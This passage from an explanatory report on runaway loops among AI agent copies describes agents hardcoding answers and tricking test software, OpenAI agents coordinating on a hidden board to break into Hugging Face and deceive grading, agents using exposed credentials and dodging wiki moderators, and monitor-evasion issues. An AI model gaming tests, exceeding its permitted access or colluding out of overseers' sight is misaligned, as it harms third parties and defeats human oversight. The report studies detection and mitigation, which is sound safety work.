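| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All seven models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

A cheating peer had a small effect on average but a large effect on DeepSeek. Most of the other models had little room to change their rate of cheating or had already decided what to do before the peer posted. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written the expected wrong answer into its code before the peer posted anything, and it never read the message. The instructions may help explain the high starting rates of cheating, since they said that the task is accepted when all tests pass. A similar sentence set off cheating in Vaid's teams.

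The honest peer had the larger effect overall. It showed that leaving a test failing was acceptable, which the agents might otherwise have doubted after being criticised for three failed attempts.

Agents also picked up the peer's excuse for cheating. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that had heard from a cheating peer described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent peer. Agents often turned "everyone does it" into a local rule, and one Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites".

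But few agents passed any of this on. Only 60 of the 1,260 posted in the chat, and Ozer and colleagues found no clear sign that cheating spread among the three real agents. DeepSeek agents that read a post from a real teammate cheated 65% of the time, compared with 60% of those that didn't. Even an easily persuaded copy can't affect others if it leaves no trace for them to see. In Vaid's teams, the software published every submission, so the copies didn't have to decide to share anything. That difference may matter as much for a loop as the difference in how readily agents cheated.

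### When honest solutions crowd out the cheat

In a shared code base, cheating also competes with honest work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for passing a flawed test until the models learned to trick the testing software into reporting a pass. The researchers then had other models write code for new problems, with three, five or ten of the small models' passing submissions as references.

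Copying differed greatly between models, and the models ranked differently than Vaid's results would suggest. With one of the two small models as the source, Claude Opus 4.7 adopted the trick in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of references. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. However, testing only a single attempt can understate the risk. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and received the error messages, it used the trick in roughly 15% to 25% of those cases.

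The researchers then removed the source and passed the submissions down a chain in which every coder was a copy of the same clean model. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally made the trick rarer at each step. On problems that the model could solve honestly at most half the time, the trick survived in several chains, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro it became more common. Comments justifying the trick also became more frequent and more persuasive as copies rewrote the code.

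Hu and colleagues derive a version of the reproduction number for this setting:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of references each coder sees, θ is the chance that it adopts the trick when exactly one reference contains it, and u is its success rate when no reference contains it. The formula applies while the trick is still rare and assumes that no coder invents it independently. With five references and a 10% chance of adoption, R is about 0.6 if the model solves 80% of the problems honestly, and 2.5 if it solves only 20%. So the same copies can be prone to a loop on hard problems but not on easy ones, even if they are equally willing to cheat on both.

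### Originating and adopting

These experiments measure two different tendencies, since a copy may rarely think of a bad strategy but readily follow one that another agent supplies. This distinction is central to how Wu and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, explain groups of agents getting out of control. They describe the process as an epidemic that starts with a rare deviation, which they call a mutation. Contagion occurs when other agents receive and adopt the strategy, and recovery occurs when an affected agent returns to safe behaviour.

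One study tested agents in 20 scenarios, such as releasing software, handling medical information and approving refunds. In its main comparison of four models, agents took a forbidden action in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks after exposure to another agent's unsafe work in progress.

Part of that rise reflects a willingness to follow harmful instructions from anyone. When the researchers directly asked for the same forbidden action, Qwen3.8-27B complied in 90% of scenarios, close to its 95% after exposure. The inherited work made a large difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which complied in 40% of scenarios when asked and 85% after exposure. The agent may have assumed the earlier agent's plan was already authorised, or it may have only finished what was half done. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

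Each model tried each scenario once per condition, so the 5% is a single failure in 20. The other outcomes don't all count as resistance or recovery, because some agents timed out or failed in the attempt. Wu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak. They measured whether exposed agents acted on the strategy, not whether those agents would pass it on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied self-spreading ideas in a group where the first affected agent could contact only one other agent, which could in turn reach the rest. The ideas seldom got past that second agent. The researchers concluded that such ideas pose "a real but currently limited risk".

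Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to tell whether an agent picked up rule-breaking from its peers or came to it independently, because nobody assigns agents to their peers at random. OpenAI agents that found a shared message board in July 2026 cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack. But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

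## What happened when 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents introduced the first cheat themselves, whereas in Vaid's experiments a researcher usually planted it.

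Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published one, and Wijk and two colleagues wrote the other after working at OpenAI's offices. Two of these three researchers came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Tasks with no solution

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Agents were told that any other method would count as a failure. For perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs, the data can't be retrieved through the flaw.

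According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Many that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Some found a service that supplied software packages to all the agents, and there they noticed signs of other agents.

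On the evening of 8 July, one agent decided that its task was impossible and left a short request for ideas where other agents might see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The number of agents on the board grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. Over the next three hours, growth slowed to a doubling time of nearly six hours, perhaps because most of the agents likely to look in that place had already done so. Many more joined after OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. But even if OpenAI ran only 20,000 agents in total, just 6% of them found the board.

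### From 20% to over 90%

In the first hours, agents mostly asked questions and tried to solve their tasks together. Larger projects soon followed. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they believed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore tried to deceive the grading system, with hundreds of them working together.

OpenAI ran no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

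Some agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about how the grading worked. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in that project. One agent then extracted data from a Hugging Face server. Another repeated the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join.

Participation rose to over 90% among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some may have taken part only briefly. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

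### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grading system or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
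| Explore whatever was available | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help peers or return a favour | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, few agents joined simply because others had. Almost all had a reason related to their own task, but that reason was often based on the mistaken belief about grading, which agents repeated to one another on the board.

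Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

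Some agents refused to take part, including one that concluded the activity was "clearly unethical." But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

### Hold, stop and veto

The agents also developed their own ways to restrain one another. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait and STOP or VETO to block an action, and they named an "owner" for some shared tasks. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea.

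Other attempts worked less well. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. Another complained that its peers had ignored its requests to pause. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action.

These conventions mostly governed how agents carried out the attack. Neither account describes a veto of the attack itself, and the agent that blocked the email had probably joined in the hacking.

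The agents were better at correcting factual mistakes on the board when evidence came back quickly. One agent volunteered for a risky experiment on its own container (the isolated computer environment it ran in) and then stopped posting. Within about ten minutes, others were warning against repeating the test. When an agent predicted a wave of container resets that didn't happen, others soon rejected the prediction. The belief about grading lasted much longer. An agent normally stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not report that it had passed.

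### How the activity ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Two batches with different starting times stopped together, and the agents had not been discussing an approaching deadline. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know what it was.

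The agents may also have been losing interest. The attack had produced little that helped with grading, and one leading agent seemed to lose interest after its helpers found no link between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. But the sudden stop makes it impossible to tell whether the group would have corrected itself. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

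A later group of agents found the board after the agents that built it were gone, and they too began signing messages. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that responders then stopped the tests and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

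### What six days of investigation could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits. Their coverage of the board itself was good, as they could link 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to an agent whose transcript they had.

The researchers could not read all of the material themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes, some of which took the researchers a long time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The researchers could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them.

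OpenAI also chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training.

The lack of a comparison group is the biggest gap in the evidence on whether this was a runaway loop. The analysis covers only agents that took part in the board, so it can't show what similar agents did without it.

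### Was it a runaway loop?

The evidence for a runaway loop is strongest on 11 July. Agents responded to the posted result by switching to the attack, and then posted further results. Newcomers found a board increasingly devoted to the attack and quickly joined it. This meets the first two tests for a runaway loop, because copies responded to traces and their responses strengthened those traces. The third test, a departure from the independent baseline, is harder to apply.

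Thousands of agents with impossible tasks had the same reason to look for a way around them. During a training run in May, an agent that couldn't find a file had already used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to search for it, so a single agent could take a first step of this kind on its own. The later attack went much further, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have.

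**Agents repeatedly had the same idea independently.** On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking for a missing file, and others soon left notes too. OpenAI erased that board when it replaced the package service on 6 July. Agents had a new board two days later, and about five hours after that, an agent started the main board without knowing about that one. As with the booksellers' prices, the reset removed the accumulated result without removing its cause.

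Agents created personal mailboxes on the board both independently and by copying. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. About eight hours after that, an agent inspected a third mailbox, which was seven minutes old, and imitated it by making its own. This was the first clear case of copying that the researchers found.

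The repeated discoveries may not have been fully independent, though, because training could have connected them. OpenAI trained the main model while agents were using the earlier board. The company found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run, and it believes that training reinforced the behaviour. If so, a feedback loop through training made the faster loop on the board more likely.

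OpenAI kept adding agents, so part of the growth from 76 participants to 1,200 reflects the launch schedule and the growth can't be used to calculate a reproduction number. New launches don't explain the jump from 20% to over 90%, however, because that figure covers agents that were already there.

**Some agents gave orders.** One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Ants in a mill have no such organiser. But orders were not the main reason agents joined the attack, since only 25 of the 100 agents in the table joined because of an assignment.

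About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's involvement shows that agents didn't need identical weights to join the attack. Nobody can say which model was more likely to join without knowing how many agents of each found the board.

The switch on 11 July might also have been a sensible response to news. A confirmed way into Hugging Face was evidence that the project could succeed, so hundreds of agents might have joined mainly because they read that one post, rather than because others had joined. The remark about "peers doing it" suggests that agents were also influenced by others joining, as they were by a peer's example in Vaid's experiments. But the records don't show how much each process contributed.

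The most likely explanation combines the two, with impossible tasks repeatedly pushing agents towards cheating and the board then concentrating their efforts on one target. Showing some agents the confirmed result, but hiding that others were taking part, would have separated the effect of the result from the effect of knowing that others were involved.

### Did the agents come to see themselves as a swarm?

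Some agents called the group a "swarm" or a "collective". The online essay *When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that this language helped the behaviour spread. An agent that thinks of itself as part of a swarm may address other agents as fellow members, which encourages them to think the same way. It may also become more willing to follow assignments and put the group's interests first.

This is a conjecture based on a few excerpts that OpenAI had presented before the full accounts appeared. The essay proposes testing it by checking whether collective language became more common over time and whether the agents that used it also deferred more to the group. Wijk and colleagues did not report either test.

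A reader of the essay suggested a simpler explanation, that agents helped others in the hope of getting help back. Later evidence gives this only limited support. Explicit trades were rare, and some agents risked their own tasks in experiments that could benefit only others. Several of those agents thought they had little chance of passing anyway, so they may have felt they had little to lose. A general method of cheating would also have helped nearly everybody on the board, so agents had a reason to cooperate whatever they called themselves.

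### The German wiki

A separate episode is better evidence of copying. In June 2026, thousands of agents used DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, to help one another with a timed test. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 names over about six weeks. Only three used the word "swarm", so agents can evidently cooperate on a large scale while rarely using the word. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident.

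According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents started posting links on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. When agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Edits fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, and resumed briefly in early July.

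Each agent ran for only about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so habits could pass from one agent to the next only through the wiki. Its public record shows what each agent wrote and what it could see beforehand. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used this record to test three simple models in which agents copy what they see. The models reproduced how many agents gathered on each page and which name parts became common, and they explained why pages were consistent internally but differed from one another.

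Local copying explains why each page developed its own conventions. If the agents had only been following habits they all shared from training, the pages should have looked much more alike. Copying doesn't explain why the agents went to the wiki, though, and copying a page's format is a smaller step than joining an attack.

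## How can a loop be noticed while it is still small?

OpenAI had warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the company's internal network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scan to a hacking test and saw agents using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July heavy agent traffic took the service down. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, while the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance. The company didn't detect the later activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

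### Tests before deployment

The basic test is to run the same population twice, once with the copies able to see one another's work and once without. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone but usually did after seeing an accepted cheat, so Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. Both runs need the same instructions, because one sentence about cheats being accepted was enough to make many isolated agents cheat.

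Copies that are meant to be isolated also have to be isolated in practice. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents in parallel. With the default settings of one tool, mini-SWE-agent, they could read three freshly generated markers in one agent's container from inside another agent's container. Cutting off the receiving container's network blocked this. The probe shows that a path existed, but not that an agent would have found it.

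If testers plant a seed they wrote themselves, the population could look much safer than it is. Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

A single run can easily miss a loop that starts only sometimes. If the loop starts in one run in ten, eight parallel runs have a 43% chance of all looking healthy (0.9^8), and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Testers should compare the runs with the independent baseline as well as with one another, because large groups can reach the same skewed outcome every time. The song experiment made both comparisons by measuring unpredictability and divergence.

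Group size needs testing too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports that group size has a non-linear effect that varies by model, so a result at one size may not hold at another. But size alone may have little effect, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in Vaid's teams of 256 with an empty record. *CollabSim* (2026) reports that agreement fell as groups grew in one task and rose in another. In the second task, the agents agreed because they were all choosing private investments to avoid being exploited, not because they were cooperating.

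Even a careful test gives the rare events that start loops few chances to occur. A week of deployment with 10,000 copies contains 16,800 times as many hours of work as a one-hour test with 100 copies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the system's exposure to real consequences.

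### What to watch in a running group

Message volume is the easiest signal to monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that the main board in the Hugging Face incident went from one message to more than a thousand within hours, so even a crude limit would have raised an alarm. But volume also jumps when an operator launches more agents, and some loops don't increase it. In Vaid's teams, each agent submitted code every round whether it cheated or not, so the number of submissions would have stayed flat while cheating spread.

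Rising similarity between copies' outputs can reveal a loop even when the volume of output does not. Copies produce similar outputs even before they interact, so their similarity has to be compared with that of copies working independently. A measure based on shared words can miss outputs narrowing to fewer ideas if the copies keep using new words. Rising similarity also doesn't always indicate a loop, since the copies may all have found the right answer.

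The share of new actions that cite another copy comes closer to measuring influence, but it misses influence that a copy doesn't mention. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. Software can instead record which entries each copy opened before it acted. This gives a list of possible influences, though a copy may ignore an entry it opened.

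### Counting what each action triggers

The branching ratio is the average number of further actions that each action directly triggers. It is a reproduction number that counts actions instead of copies. A value above 1 means that actions trigger a growing number of further actions.

Suppose copies have started switching off a slow test, and a log covers one hour of this. The log also records which earlier action prompted each new one.

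| Action | Minute | Prompted by | Further actions it prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | Action 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | None | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | Action 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 27 | Action 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 35 | Action 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 38 | Action 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 44 | Action 5 | 1 so far |
| 9 | 49 | Action 6 | 0 so far |
| 10 | 52 | Action 7 | 0 so far |
| 11 | 55 | Action 7 | 0 so far |
| 12 | 58 | Action 8 | 0 so far |

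If a response always comes within 20 minutes, only the first seven of the twelve actions have had time to trigger all their responses. Those seven triggered nine others, so the better estimate of the ratio is 9/7, or about 1.3. Dividing the ten actions that have a trigger by all twelve gives 0.83. That method can never give a value above 1, however fast the behaviour spreads, because it counts recent actions that haven't had time to trigger anything.

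Seven actions are too few to estimate the ratio reliably. If each action triggers others independently and at the same average rate, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.6 to 2.4. Telling a ratio of 0.8 from 1 would take about 80 actions, and more if a few copies do most of the spreading. In the simulated attacks of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three largest spreaders directly affected 19, 16 and 12 agents, and each was the most-read agent in its run, so the most-read copies are a good place to look first.

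Most logs don't record what prompted an action. An analyst can then fit a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, in which every action temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α · e^(−β(t − t_i))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of actions at time t, μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier actions, at times t_i. Each action raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at rate β. The branching ratio is n = α/β. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), which applies the model to pain episodes in sickle cell disease, explains that the process settles only if n is below 1. The average rate is then μ/(1 − n). With a background rate of 2 actions an hour, the average is 4 an hour at n = 0.5 and 20 at n = 0.9.

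*Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) uses a shortcut by Hardiman and Bouchaud that needs only the number of events in each time window. For long windows,

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance).

If a group averages 4 actions per window with a variance of 25, n is about 0.6. If the actions are independent, the variance is close to the mean and n is near zero. This shortcut can't give a value above 1, so it can show that a group is approaching the threshold but not how far past it the group has gone.

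Outside events can bias both methods. The bankruptcy study adjusted for the economic cycle, which makes many firms fail together without one failure causing another. New batches of agents, such as those OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, could similarly look like self-excitation. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) describes another bias, which arises when recording starts partway through and misses earlier events that still have an effect.

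*HawkesLLM* (2026) fits a version with several sources of events to a text simulation run by agents. It checks stability with a table of how strongly each source excites every other source. This matters for groups whose members have different roles, such as copies that draft and copies that review.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect known as critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) reviews the evidence for it.

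Deviations fade more slowly as the loop gain, g, approaches 1, because g is the fraction of a deviation that remains after each trip round the loop. After five trips, a deviation of 100 shrinks to about 3 when g is 0.5, but only to about 77 when g is 0.95. If small random disturbances keep arriving, their effects also accumulate. The variance of the total deviation is 1/(1 − g²) times the variance of one disturbance, which is 1.3 times at g = 0.5 and about 10 times at g = 0.95. An operator could watch for wider swings, or introduce a harmless oddity, such as a strange file name, and time how long copies keep using it.

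Critics have found both false alarms and missed warnings. Wagner and Eisenman (2015) describe signals that falsely predict an abrupt loss of sea ice. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this signal also failed to give useful warning of honey bee colony collapse.

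A large enough push can also tip a group that was nowhere near a threshold. In the opinion model of De Marzo and colleagues, adding enough supporters of one side moves a stable group into the other basin, and no slowdown has to come first. Similarly, one reproduced result on the OpenAI agents' board redirected hundreds of them within hours. Recovery times seem more useful for gradual changes, such as an operator steadily adding copies or keeping shared notes for longer.

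### How many loops do monitors catch?

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that estimates how much each agent's activity helps predict another agent's next action, beyond what can be predicted from that other agent's own history. The monitor combines data on messages, memory, tools and program execution. It raises an alarm when influence grows and its separate patterns of spread become more tightly linked, if the change persists or is abrupt enough.

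The table shows results for groups of agents running on AutoGen, a common software framework. Every method had a threshold that produced false alarms in 5% of healthy runs.

| Method | Cascades caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| Language model reading the full record afterwards | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| Language model reading the last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
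| Language model reading one turn | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| Check for improbable text | 13.2% | 7.6% |

Reading more of the interaction helped, which makes sense if each message looks harmless alone. But these cascades came from injected attacks, and a spontaneous loop may have no malicious text and no clear start. The test also had only 169 healthy scenarios, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about eight false alarms per framework. That sample is too small to measure the much lower rates a large deployment needs.

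*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) reports an 89.4% detection rate for false statements that build up as a system retrieves documents and reasons over them in stages. Its monitor flagged them after 2.1 stages on average. However, these errors pass from one stage to the next and don't necessarily loop back to where they started.

A monitor can also score well by detecting the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, on committees in which some agents had secret instructions to steer a vote. Such monitors had looked nearly perfect in earlier tests, but in those tests every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. The study added agents that received the instruction and refused. Its version of one published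 detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders.

They then trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to collude. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote. The best monitor that saw only the agents' public positions caught 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the target option. Nobody instructs copies to enter a runaway loop, so a monitor that mainly detects instructions could miss the loop.

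OpenAI says its current monitor, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. A result for one known incident can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 healthy groups and 5 runaway ones. A detector that catches all 5 and has a 1% false-alarm rate raises 100 false alarms and 5 true ones, so only about 5% of its alarms are right. The table applies the same calculation to other detectors, assuming their test results would hold in this deployment.

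| Detector | False-alarm rate | Runaway groups caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1% | 5 of 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Stricter example | 0.1% | 5 of 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 1% | 2.3 on average | 100 | 2.2% |
| CASPIAN on AutoGen | 5% | 4.3 on average | 500 | 0.9% |

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If a detector checks each healthy group every hour and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 21% of healthy groups will trigger at least one within a day.

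Still, the first detector reduces the search from 10,005 groups to 105, which is useful if the response is to read a log. Shutting down every flagged group, however, would stop 20 healthy groups for each runaway one. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In a third of them, the fault was detected, but this never led to the faulty state being removed. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs that succeeded because a fault was detected.

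### When the monitor is another copy

Operators often use one model to check another, and a second check seems to offer an easy way to weed out mistakes. It helps much less if both models make the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

F = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

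where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims, independent checkers both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 4.2%. A copy that makes exactly the same mistakes has a correlation of 1, so the figure stays at 10% and the second check adds nothing.

Choosing a second checker from another model family may help only slightly. In one set of tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second checker's accuracy also matters. In the example above, if the second checker is replaced with one that has a 15% error rate and an error correlation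 of 0.26 with the first, both are wrong in 4.3% of cases, slightly worse than before.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two checkers both accept "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", both have made a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers contain no contradiction, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

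Models can also judge their own work less accurately in the context where they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write code and rate whether it was correct. In a new context, the models rated a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time. When they gave the rating in the same response as the code, the figure fell to 89%. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias.

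A monitoring copy should start with a fresh context instead of judging work it has just done. This removes the bias towards its own recent actions, but not the blind spots in its weights. If the monitor reads the group's messages, it may also accept any false premise they share. Message counts and branching ratios don't depend on the monitor's judgment, so they can reveal a surge that every copy considers reasonable.

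## What slows or stops a loop, and what does that cost?

Halving any factor in the reproduction number R (readers per trace, chance of adoption or time active) halves R, so an operator can slow a loop by reducing whichever factor causes the least disruption. A hard limit on activity leaves R unchanged but stops the process after a set amount of work.

### Fewer readers

Isolating every copy reduces R to zero but also ends all cooperation, so designers more often use sparse links, where each copy reads the work of only a few others.

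*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes experiments that tracked how harmful and useful information moved through groups of agents. Both kinds had less influence when links were sparse and more when they were dense. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) mentions other work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors but still passed on useful information. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) cites debates in which sparse links preserved or improved the agents' reasoning with less computation. These findings are compatible if copies adopt useful information more readily than errors, because some level of contact would then be high enough to spread a good result but too low to spread an error.

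How agents are linked also matters. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26% of agents when an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another and 34% when the links were random, though the study had little power to detect such a difference. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments, clusters instead helped a borderline claim to spread. Clusters expose the same few agents repeatedly. This probably helped the claim spread because agents needed to hear it from several contacts, but added little in Vaid's networks, where one example was often enough to make an agent cheat.

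Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three group structures by making one agent in each group faulty. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat groups, where agents exchange messages in both directions, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The researchers attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to a higher-level agent that can compare several versions of the answer.

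There were only two systems of each type, and they also differed in other ways. In all six, the faulty agent was a worker, never the agent that produced the final result. A hierarchy could do much worse if its leader were faulty, because every other agent may read what the leader writes. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old.

### What group structure does to ideas

A group structure that keeps errors from spreading can also narrow the group's ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a research topic and write a proposal, with 50 separate discussions for each of 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different ideas in a set of texts. The score matched human experts' judgments of variety in 87% of comparisons.

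Leaderless groups of agents playing early-career researchers scored 8.08 for the range of their ideas, while groups of agents playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals received slightly higher marks for quality, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but the judge was the same language model that had written most of the proposals. Groups led by a senior expert also produced a narrow range of ideas.

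Leadership can't be the only cause of low variety, because groups with no assigned roles produced about as little variety as those with a leader. Expertise can't be the only cause either, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when all agents spoke as equals. Chen and colleagues attribute the low variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

The two studies are consistent if the effect of a lead agent depends on when it steps in. It can catch an error by comparing answers the other agents wrote separately, but if it directs the discussion from the start, it gives them all the same trace to follow.

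Larger groups added little variety. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Keeping groups small loses little variety, at least on this task. Dividing a group into subgroups also kept substantive criticism going later into the discussion. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, however, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, but the agents' personas also differed in that comparison.

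### Less adoption

A copy that forms its own judgment before reading the other copies' judgments has something to compare them with. Chen and colleagues tested this with the nominal group technique, a method from human meetings in which everyone writes down ideas before seeing anyone else's. Groups that used it started with more varied ideas than groups that began by talking.

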